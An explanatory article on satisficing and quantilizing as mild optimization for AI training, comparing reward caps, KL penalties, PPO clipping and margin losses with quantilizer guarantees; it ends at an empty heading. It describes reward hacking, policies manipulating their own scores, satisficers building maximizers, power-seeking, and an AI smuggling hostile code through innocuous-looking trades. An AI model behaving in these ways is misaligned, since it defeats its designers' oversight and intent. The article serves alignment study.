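# Satisficing training objectives as a form of mild optimization

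## The training devices and the theory they are compared with

A satisficing training objective rewards an AI system for doing well enough rather than as well as possible. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Designers can seldom specify exactly what they want, so they give the system a score that roughly tracks it. A system that pushes the score far enough may raise it in ways nobody wanted. Some alignment theorists conclude that an AI should pursue its goal only up to a point, and they have proposed designs for agents that would do this. Engineers who train language models have meanwhile built limits into training, often just to keep it stable. Those limits may or may not provide the safety the theorists had in mind.

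### How a language model learns from a score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. Picking tokens one after another produces a response to a prompt, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Engineers first train it to predict very large amounts of text and then, usually, to imitate example answers written by people. Next, they train it using scores on its own responses.

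The best-known version of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. A wider gap between two scores means a higher predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The updated policy then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Engineers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy, to measure how far the policy has moved. Scores can also come from other sources. In mathematics or programming, a rule can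 check the final answer or run tests, and for other tasks a second language model can judge the responses.

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for the score, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the reference policy's probability. Training without any limit looks for the $\theta$ that maximizes the average score of the policy's own responses:

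$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward $r$ is only a proxy for the true reward, which is whatever the designers actually want. A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else. The people who made the comparisons sometimes picked an answer that only looked better. Rule-based rewards have gaps too, since a program can pass its tests without working correctly.

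Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to observe how a proxy reward and the true reward diverge. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. They call this overoptimization. Their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, so it captures only part of the problem.

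Overoptimized models can be easy to spot. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters as signs. Other cases are subtler. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives needlessly long answers as an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns proxy reward by exploiting flaws in that reward instead of behaving as intended.

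### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when policymakers start using it to steer the economy. This is now called Goodhart's law, a name that covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four types by mechanism.

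Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the proxy equals the goal plus some random error, then picking the highest proxy values also favors large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall players do tend to be better, but the ones chosen will be worse than someone who treated height as a direct measure of ability would expect. This failure is fairly benign in its simplest form, where the true score $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy then brings on average $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of true score, or half a point if the variances are equal. The true score grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The gold score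 in their experiments did fall, so either the noise had some other distribution or another mechanism was at work.

They suspect extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose the longer responses in a reward model's training data were always better. The reward model then gives longer responses higher scores, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

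In causal Goodhart, a proxy is correlated with the goal, but someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. For example, umbrella use is correlated with rain, but carrying an umbrella will not make it rain.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own aims. In a possibly apocryphal story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. In language-model training, the policy itself could be the second agent and deliberately manipulate its score. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models could.

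According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four forms tend to appear one after another as optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. This ordering is a good part of the case for mild optimization, because optimizing a flawed score lightly may never cause the worst failures. It also makes good results under light optimization weak evidence about what would happen under heavy optimization.

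### Agents that hold back

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for extreme ways to score higher. The wiki page *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than using more resources to raise the probability that the car is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999.

Theorists have proposed two main designs for such an agent. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold, for example any plan with at least a 95% chance of a pink car. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in 2015, picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution of actions, ranked by score. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests using a distribution of actions a human might take, weighted by how likely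 a human is to take them. With $q=0.1$, the agent picks from the best tenth of that distribution. An action that hardly any human would take stays improbable even if a flawed score ranks it first, so a quantilizer's expected cost is guaranteed to be at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution.

Quantilizers translate fairly directly to language models, with responses as the actions, the proxy reward as the score, and the reference policy as the trusted distribution. It remains unclear whether anything in ordinary training keeps the policy as close to the reference policy as a quantilizer stays to its trusted distribution.

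### Five devices and what each limits

A reward cap limits the score. In its hard form it replaces the proxy reward with

$$r_{\text{cap}}(x,y)=\min\big(r(x,y),\,c\big)$$

where $c$ is the ceiling. One of the ceilings that Fu and colleagues tried was 5. Every response that scores above $c$ earns the same, so training has no reason to prefer one of them to another. Their own method approaches its ceiling gradually:

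$$r_{\text{soft}}(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference response to the same prompt. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and its value here is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $y$ to $y_{\text{ref}}$. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98. Another 4 points add less than 0.02. The incentive to score higher shrinks quickly but, unlike under a hard cap, never disappears.

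A KL penalty limits distance from the reference policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which tells how many times likelier a response has become than it was under the reference policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a policy drops the worse half of the reference policy's responses, counted by probability, and doubles the probability of each of the others. Every response it gives then has a ratio of 2, and the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. In practice engineers estimate the average by sampling responses from the policy and subtracting the reference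 policy's log-probability from the policy's own. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the weight $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. The penalty is steep when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy would almost never give. Because it is an average, though, a low divergence is compatible with a huge ratio on a few rare responses. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use some form of this penalty.

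PPO clipping limits the size of one update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm then takes several steps of adjustment on that same batch. For the token at position $t$, let $\rho_t$ be its probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. Let $A_t$, the advantage, estimate how much better things went after that token than expected. Training maximizes the average of

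$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 and turned out well. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further brings no gain in that round. For a token that turned out badly, the incentive to lower it ends at 0.08. The next round starts afresh from the new probabilities, so the range moves along with the policy and does not stay anchored to the reference policy.

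Clipping was designed to keep training stable. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no limit averaged −0.39. They judged each run by the same reward it had trained on, so the results don't show what clipping does when that reward is wrong.

Early stopping limits the amount of training. Engineers can simply fix the number of steps in advance, or they can watch a separate evaluation. *EvalStop* (2026), written for computing clusters that many training jobs share, ends a job after $k$ declines in a row. If $E_t$ is the evaluation score of the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) at time $t$, training halts at the first $T$ for which

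$$E_T<E_{T-1}<\dots<E_{T-k}$$

and the checkpoint from $T-k$, just before the decline, survives. A great deal hangs on $E$. An evaluation with the same blind spots as the proxy reward will keep rising while the true reward falls, and the rule will not fire.

A margin loss limits the gap that training demands between two responses. It belongs to a family of methods that skip the cycle of sampling and scoring and train the policy directly on pairs, each with a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. *SLiC-HF* (2023) uses a hinge loss, which training tries to make small:

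$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The margin $\delta$ is the required gap between the two log-probabilities. With $\delta=1$, the better response must become about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. Once it is, the loss is zero and the pair stops changing the parameters. The full method adds a second term that rewards the policy for keeping certain target responses likely, which holds it near its starting point. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that $\delta$ can be a constant or can depend on how much the two responses differ in quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that compares density ratios instead of raw probabilities, so whether a pair's loss reaches zero depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

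Some losses that include a margin still favor widening the score gap without limit. Lambert describes one that Meta used to train the reward model for Llama 2, a language model. It subtracts the margin from the score gap inside a smooth logarithmic loss, which shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so the margin increases the pressure for separation without setting a stopping point.

### What it would take to bound the harm

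Each device limits something, but it may not bound the harm done when the proxy is wrong. This harm can be measured as how far the trained policy's true reward falls below the reference policy's. A device bounds the harm if designers who know only that the reference policy is tolerable on average can choose the setting ($c$, $\beta$, $\epsilon$, $k$ or $\delta$) and calculate the worst possible loss in advance. The bound must hold whatever flaws the proxy has and however thoroughly training exploits them.

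Theorists can try to prove such a bound or construct a case that breaks it. Experimenters can use the device while training against a proxy with known flaws, and track the true reward. Because anything that slows training also delays the fall in true reward, the device should be credited only if it achieves a higher true reward than the same run without it, stopped at the same proxy reward.

Even a device that passed this test would limit training, which is different from limiting how hard the trained agent optimizes. Satisficers and quantilizers are agents that limit their own optimization when they choose actions. The five devices act on the algorithm that changes the policy's parameters, and none of them writes a stopping rule into the policy. Suppose engineers train a travel-booking agent with a capped reward. Training gives no extra reward for saving the last few cents on a fare, but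 the finished agent might still compare ten thousand itineraries to save them if it reached the cap through habits of exhaustive search. An agent trained with an uncapped reward that penalized wasted effort might book the first decent flight and stop.

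## What theory promises for satisficers and quantilizers

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they cannot compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, does not know which offers will arrive next month, so they settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. In Simon's account, the threshold lets people stop a search that would take too much effort to finish. AI theorists use the same threshold but mostly leave out the search. Their definition does not specify which option the agent takes when many meet the threshold, and this omission causes most of the trouble with satisficers.

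### Two ways to write "enough" into a goal

The obvious way to make an AI paint one car pink and stop is to cap its utility. *Mild optimization* considers a utility function worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds no utility.

The AI can never be completely sure that a car is pink, though, because the paint might peel or a camera might be faulty. It therefore ranks plans by expected utility, which here is the probability that at least one car is pink. Repainting the car, posting a guard and painting a few spares might raise that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, so a plan with these extras ranks higher. If there is always a slightly better plan that uses slightly more energy, an agent that maximizes this capped utility has a reason to use all the energy it can reach to become more certain of one pink car, even though additional pink cars add no utility.

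The other approach, satisficing, puts the threshold on expected utility itself, which permits mild behavior but doesn't require it. With a threshold of 0.95, painting one car and stopping qualifies, but so does a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success, whatever it does to the rest of the world.

These approaches differ in whether the cap is applied before or after averaging. A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post about satisficers gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips that is offered a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips. The expected number is ten, so the gamble passes a threshold of nine expected paperclips, although it will almost certainly produce none. If the designers cap the count at nine before averaging, the gamble is worth almost nothing and the agent just makes nine paperclips. It then faces the problem of the pink car and keeps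 recounting them. The reward cap in language-model training is also applied before averaging.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

One extreme plan open to a satisficer is to stop being a satisficer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, makes the argument for agents that can rewrite themselves. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge:

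$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a maximizer of }U\text{ acts}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{a satisficer of }U\text{ acts}]$$

If some complicated strategy would bring the satisficer to its threshold, handing control to a maximizer would do so too. For an agent that can easily edit its own code, handing over control may be much less work than carrying out the strategy. The handover can fall short of the threshold if other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.

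Several readers replied that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by changing. One of them then described a case in which a satisficer does gain. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects $\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 9=8.5$, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect nine, so she would meet her target by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

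She could instead choose a complete strategy before the show. "Refuse the first prize" is then worth nine, so she doesn't need to change her code. She plays exactly as a maximizer would, but only because the target requires it; with a target of eight, she could accept either prize. The post's title is therefore somewhat too strong. Satisficers have no general drive to become maximizers, but they also have no rule against it, and in some situations it is the easiest acceptable thing to do.

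*Mild optimization* describes this weakness by distinguishing reflective consistency from reflective stability. An agent design is reflectively consistent if the agent would approve building another agent of the same design, and reflectively stable if it would approve only that design. Satisficers are consistent but not stable. This matters even for agents that cannot modify their own code, because a satisficer might build a separate maximizer, reach its threshold, and leave the maximizer running. Even within an ordinary planning program, "take the highest-ranked candidate" is as easy to write as "take any good candidate". The page allows an exception for an agent that uses only fixed, known algorithms that do not maximize and builds nothing more complex than a pocket calculator, but these limits would rule out most of the work people want agents to do.

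### Retargetability

Even a satisficer that builds nothing might seek power, in the sense of keeping many outcomes within reach. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer goes right in four of them, because two of the three outcomes lie there.

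A satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two arrangements where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both qualify, and it picks each half the time, so no arrangement makes it more likely to die than to survive.

The general result concerns decision rules that take a goal as input. Compare a small set of outcomes $A$ with a larger set $B$. A rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever some goal makes it favor $A$, swapping utilities among the outcomes gives a goal that makes it favor $B$. Suppose each goal that makes the rule favor $A$ yields $n$ goals that make it favor $B$, and no two of the original goals yield the same one. Then, by counting, at least $n$ times as many rearrangements of a goal make the rule favor $B$ as make it favor $A$. In Pac-Man $n$ is 2, and it can be enormous when one choice leads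 to far more outcomes than another. Turner and Tadepalli show that every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including maximizers, utility minimizers and satisficers, has this tendency if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ in a suitable sense.

The theorem shows that lowering the threshold cannot remove a tendency that comes from how the outcomes are laid out, but it does not show that satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers. A rule that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, and averaged over the six arrangements, the maximizer, the satisficer and the random picker all die one time in three. Competence matters too, because a learning algorithm too weak to find its way out of the first room of a game will stay there whatever its reward. Finally, the theorem counts possible goals, whereas designers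 choose theirs deliberately.

Larger conclusions from such theorems are in dispute. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that several of them, including this one, do not establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the case for existential risk requires. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will find power useful and therefore pursue it.

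For quantilizers, Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency only when the trusted distribution is uniform, with every option equally likely. There is little reason to trust a uniform distribution, and the case for quantilizers depends on one that makes dangerous options rare. With such a distribution, rearranging the utilities has limited effect because it cannot make a very rare option common. A quantilizer's choice depends on the trusted distribution as well as on expected utility, and its guarantee comes from the distribution.

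### The quantilizer's guarantee

Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, and let $U(a)$ be its score. A quantilizer ranks the actions from highest to lowest score and collects them in that order until their total trusted probability reaches $q$. If the last action takes the total past $q$, only the part of its probability that fits is counted. The quantilizer then picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to its counted probability.

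For example, suppose the trusted distribution gives four plans, from best to worst, probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50. A quantilizer with $q=0.2$ chooses the best plan with probability $0.05/0.2=0.25$, the second with probability $0.10/0.2=0.5$, and the third with the remaining probability of 0.25. It never chooses the fourth. This makes the best plan 5 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, whereas a maximizer, which always chooses the best plan, makes it 20 times as likely. With $q=1$, the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that the trusted distribution might produce.

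Write $P(a)$ for the quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$. By construction, every action satisfies

$$P(a)\le\frac{p(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the cost of an action, meaning any harm that the score fails to count. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[c]=\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]$$

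This proves the $1/q$ bound on expected cost. If $c=1$ for actions that cause a disaster and $c=0$ for the rest, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If the trusted distribution causes the disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ causes it at most one time in ten thousand. This holds even if the flawed score ranks the disastrous actions above everything else.

Quantilizers also get the highest expected score of any strategy with this guarantee. Suppose a strategy $P$ keeps the expected cost within $1/q$ times the trusted level for every possible cost function. Then it must satisfy $P(a)\le p(a)/q$ for every action. If some action $a^*$ broke that limit, an adversary could choose a cost function with $c(a^*)=1/p(a^*)$ and zero cost elsewhere. The trusted distribution's expected cost would be 1, while the strategy's would be $P(a^*)/p(a^*)$, which is more than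 $1/q$. A strategy gets the highest expected score within these limits by giving the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

Other ways of combining imitation with optimization can lose the quantilizer's guarantee. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) considers algorithms that choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so such an algorithm can do unlimited hidden harm. KL-penalized policies also trade score against similarity, but they spread their probability over many responses, so they need a separate analysis.

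MIRI points out that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize, so the quantilizer's guarantee gives some protection against this weakness of satisficers. If the trusted distribution hands control to a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does so at most one time in ten thousand. This protection holds only if such delegation is rare in the trusted distribution. People already hand many tasks to AI agents, and a record of ordinary human actions may include many cases of this. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) concedes that quantilizers are not always reflectively stable and suggests an extra penalty on plans that gain much more power than expected. A reader replied that some quantilizing agents can be stable, citing work that was not yet published.

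### Hidden benefits

The proof requires that costs are never negative, so it can't count benefits that offset costs, though real actions often have both. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of ordinary actions turn out very well and half very badly, for reasons that the score misses. The trusted distribution might be fine on average, yet the top 1% by score could all come from the bad half. The guarantee would still hold because the trusted distribution's expected cost was already high, but it would offer very little protection.

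Carey worked out when this matters, using a model in which the true value of an action is its explicit reward $U(a)$ plus a hidden reward $I(a)$ that the designers failed to specify. The hidden reward can be positive or negative. The trusted distribution $D$ comes from human demonstrations, which count as adequate if their average hidden reward is at least $-k$. The idea is that teachers may leave something out of their instructions only if they show it in their demonstrations.

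Suppose first that the hidden reward can be very negative but never exceeds some constant $c$ (which here is just a number). The proxy might then overrate actions enormously but underrates none of them by more than $c$. A quantilizer's expected true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

where $Q_q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. No other kind of strategy has a better guarantee.

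To see what this means for the choice of $q$, set $c=0$ and $k=0.005$, and suppose the scores of demonstrated actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| $q$ | Expected score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.045 to the score but 0.45 to the possible loss, so the guarantee falls back to the level imitation gives. The best $q$ in this example is $\sqrt{2k}$. If the demonstrations are bad enough that $k$ reaches 0.5, imitation gives the best guarantee.

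Small hidden benefits can greatly reduce the guaranteed value. If $q$ stays at 0.1 but the hidden reward can be as high as $c=0.1$, the last term of the formula becomes 0.9 and the guaranteed value falls from 0.90 to 0. In the worst case, the nine tenths of actions that the quantilizer discards all carry a hidden benefit. Those benefits can offset much larger hidden losses among the actions it keeps, so the demonstrations still look adequate on average.

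Something similar could happen in a language model if the reward model gives low scores to honest admissions of uncertainty. Even if the reference policy makes such admissions fairly often and they prevent a good deal of harm, keeping only the top tenth of responses by score might remove nearly all of them.

Suppose instead that hidden losses can never exceed $c$ while hidden benefits have no limit. A maximizer is then guaranteed the highest available score minus $c$, and an imitator is guaranteed the average demonstrated score minus $k$. The larger of these is the best available guarantee, and a quantilizer with $q$ between 0 and 1 cannot match it. For example, with scores between 0 and 1 and hidden losses of at most 0.1, the maximizer is guaranteed 0.9, while a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ is guaranteed only 0.85. The quantilizer gives up some score, and its closeness to the demonstrations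 does not improve its worst case.

If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. An adversary can assign a huge benefit to demonstrated actions that the agent drops and a huge loss to those it favors, with the benefits and losses still canceling out on average across the demonstrations.

Carey therefore finds a useful guarantee for quantilizing only when the hidden reward has an upper limit. This also limits how far quantilizers meet the standard for a device that bounds harm. Designers need to know that the reference policy's expected harm is small before counting any benefits that offset it, not just that the policy is tolerable on average. The guarantee also applies to the exact quantilizer distribution, but in practice a trained agent learns an approximation of it from a finite number of demonstrations.

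### Repeated use

A quantilizer that acts many times can multiply the expected cost by far more than $1/q$. For example, an agent might play two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and scoring that many points. The trusted distribution is uniform over that range, and $q=1/8$. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, it picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. The trusted distribution would put both numbers in that range one time in 64. If all the hidden cost comes from those cases, the agent multiplies the expected cost by 64.

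The agent could instead treat the pair of numbers as a single action and pick uniformly at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up one eighth of all pairs. The small square lies inside this region, but the expected harm from it is now only 8 times what it would be if the agent picked uniformly from all pairs.

In general, $n$ separate choices can multiply the cost by $(1/q)^n$. With $q=0.1$, ten choices can multiply it by ten billion. To keep the total factor below 100 over 1,000 choices, designers would have to set $q$ to at least about 0.995. The agent would then discard only the worst 0.5% of its options each time, so its behavior would hardly differ from the trusted distribution.

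The problem disappears if costs are additive, meaning that each action does its own harm regardless of the others. The expected total is then at most $1/q$ times the trusted level, however many choices there are. In longer tasks, where actions change the agent's situation, it is enough to limit how much more often the agent visits each situation than the trusted policy does. But costs may not add up this way. Imagine an AI that buys or sells one share of stock every minute, with a trusted distribution that does each half the time. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. The AI could choose its trades to spell out the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be only twice as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a designer who assumed additive costs would expect at most twice the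 harm, but the whole sequence would be $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely. Quantilizing each trade independently would not produce such a sequence, but a limit on individual trades would not prevent a cleverer strategy from producing it.

Gillen proposes a way to quantilize an entire plan without generating it all at once. The agent works out the target distribution over full plans, samples the first action from it, and then samples each later action given the earlier ones. This keeps the factor for the whole plan at $1/q$ when actions interact. A reader objected that exact breakdowns of this kind are rare, and that a plan made of individually likely steps may be very unlikely as a whole. Gillen answered that approximate breakdowns may be good enough, or that rejection sampling (drawing candidates and discarding some to correct the proportions) could repair the errors. He had not tested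 either idea at that point.

### How much optimization is left

Another objection is that a quantilizer is nothing new, because it performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that can output only $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. That is less than 7 bits for $q=0.01$ and about 20 bits for $q$ of one in a million.

One objection is that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer with limited output. Consider a maximizer whose strategy must fit into $n$ bits. If the trusted distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, the best $n$-bit strategy has a trusted probability of roughly $2^{-n}$. A quantilizer with $q$ at about that level will only choose strategies at least as good. Conversely, suppose a fixed random-number generator is used to list strategies drawn from the trusted distribution. About one in $2^n$ of them belongs to the top $2^{-n}$ fraction. Its position in the list takes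 about $n$ bits to write down, so a maximizer with that much output can do as well as the quantilizer. Alignment researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so according to this objection, quantilizers fail too.

However, this comparison is about scores, not the hidden costs that the guarantee covers. The first half of the argument also requires the trusted distribution to give every short strategy a reasonable probability, which a distribution of human actions does not do. Suppose some 20-bit command would start a destructive program that also earns a very high score. The maximizer with 20 bits of output sends it, but if people would almost never send that command, the quantilizer almost never does either. The objection therefore applies to quantilizers whose trusted distribution weights programs by their length, but mostly doesn't apply to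 those based on human behavior.

Gillen offers a rough intuition for how little optimization a safe quantilizer performs, but warns against trusting it too far. On this intuition, a quantilizer with $q=0.001$ over human actions is about as capable as one person in a thousand. If success requires something that almost nobody would do, a quantilizer will probably not do it. Its operators will then feel some pressure to lower $q$ in small steps.

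### Choosing q from evidence

Designers could choose $q$ by deciding how much hidden cost they will accept. Gillen objects that designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. He proposes starting from how reliable the score is. In machine learning, a generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's average error on new data of the same kind as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to test the model on examples held back from training and add a margin for chance.

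Suppose such a test shows that the score $U$ differs from the true value $V$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the trusted distribution. Since a quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely, its average error is at most $\varepsilon/q$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[U]-\frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

Designers can calculate the right-hand side for each $q$ and pick the $q$ that makes it largest. The bound has the same form as Carey's guarantee, with a measured $\varepsilon$ in place of an assumed $k$. It also accounts for hidden benefits, because an action whose score is too low also counts as an error and can no longer offset one whose score is too high.

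Gillen's own version uses a richer measure of reliability. The AI learns a distribution over possible utility functions, and the bound limits how implausible the true one can be, on average, under that distribution. The agent then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across all utility functions that fit the bound. This policy is often a quantilizer again, though sometimes it also excludes the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy to trust.

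Guaranteed error limits tend to be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for a program that recognizes handwritten digits, when its actual error was about 1.8%. A bound this loose makes the agent much more cautious than necessary. More seriously, tests on the trusted distribution provide no information about situations that never occur in it, and people can label only outcomes they can judge. Gillen adds that a network trained to optimize softly might learn to appear to do so while optimizing harder.

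A commenter on the proposal argued that almost any way of restraining a policy, including penalizing distance from a reference policy, is the best possible response to some worst-case problem. If so, proving a method optimal is fairly easy, and the more important question is whether designers should fear the worst case it guards against. A quantilizer guards against an adversary who can make any action harmful, as long as the average harm under the trusted distribution stays small. This is a reasonable way to represent a reward model whose flaws nobody has identified.

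### What a training device must do to inherit the guarantee

The cost proof uses only the inequality $P(a)\le p(a)/q$. The cost bound would therefore also apply to a trained policy that never ranked or discarded actions, if that policy satisfied the same inequality with the reference policy as the trusted distribution. Three conditions have to hold for the bound to carry over in this way.

**A bounded density ratio.** For every prompt $x$ and every response $y$,

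$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le\frac{1}{q}$$

The limit on the probability ratio must hold for every response, because the adversary in the optimality proof needs only one response that exceeds it. Limiting the average ratio, or the average of its logarithm, is therefore not enough. The ratio must also be measured over complete responses rather than individual tokens. If each token can become 1% more likely, a response of 1,000 tokens can become more than 20,000 times as likely.

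The guarantee requires a fixed and trusted reference policy. If training measures each round against the policy from the previous round, the factors multiply, so six rounds with a limit of 10 each allow a total factor of a million. The reference policy's own expected harm must also be small, and showing this for rare disasters takes many samples. If 10,000 sampled responses contain no disaster, the designers can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. With $q=0.01$, the guarantee then allows a disaster in up to 3% of the trained policy's responses. To show with the same confidence that the reference policy's rate is below one in a million, the designers would need about three million samples without a disaster.

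Suppose the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million responses. If the trained policy answers a million prompts with a density ratio of at most $1/q = 100$, the expected number of disasters can rise from one to as many as 100. This assumes that each response does its harm separately. If harm depends on how several responses combine, as it might when an agent works through a long task, the $1/q$ limit has to apply to the whole sequence.

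## KL penalties and best-of-n sampling measured against the quantilizer's guarantee

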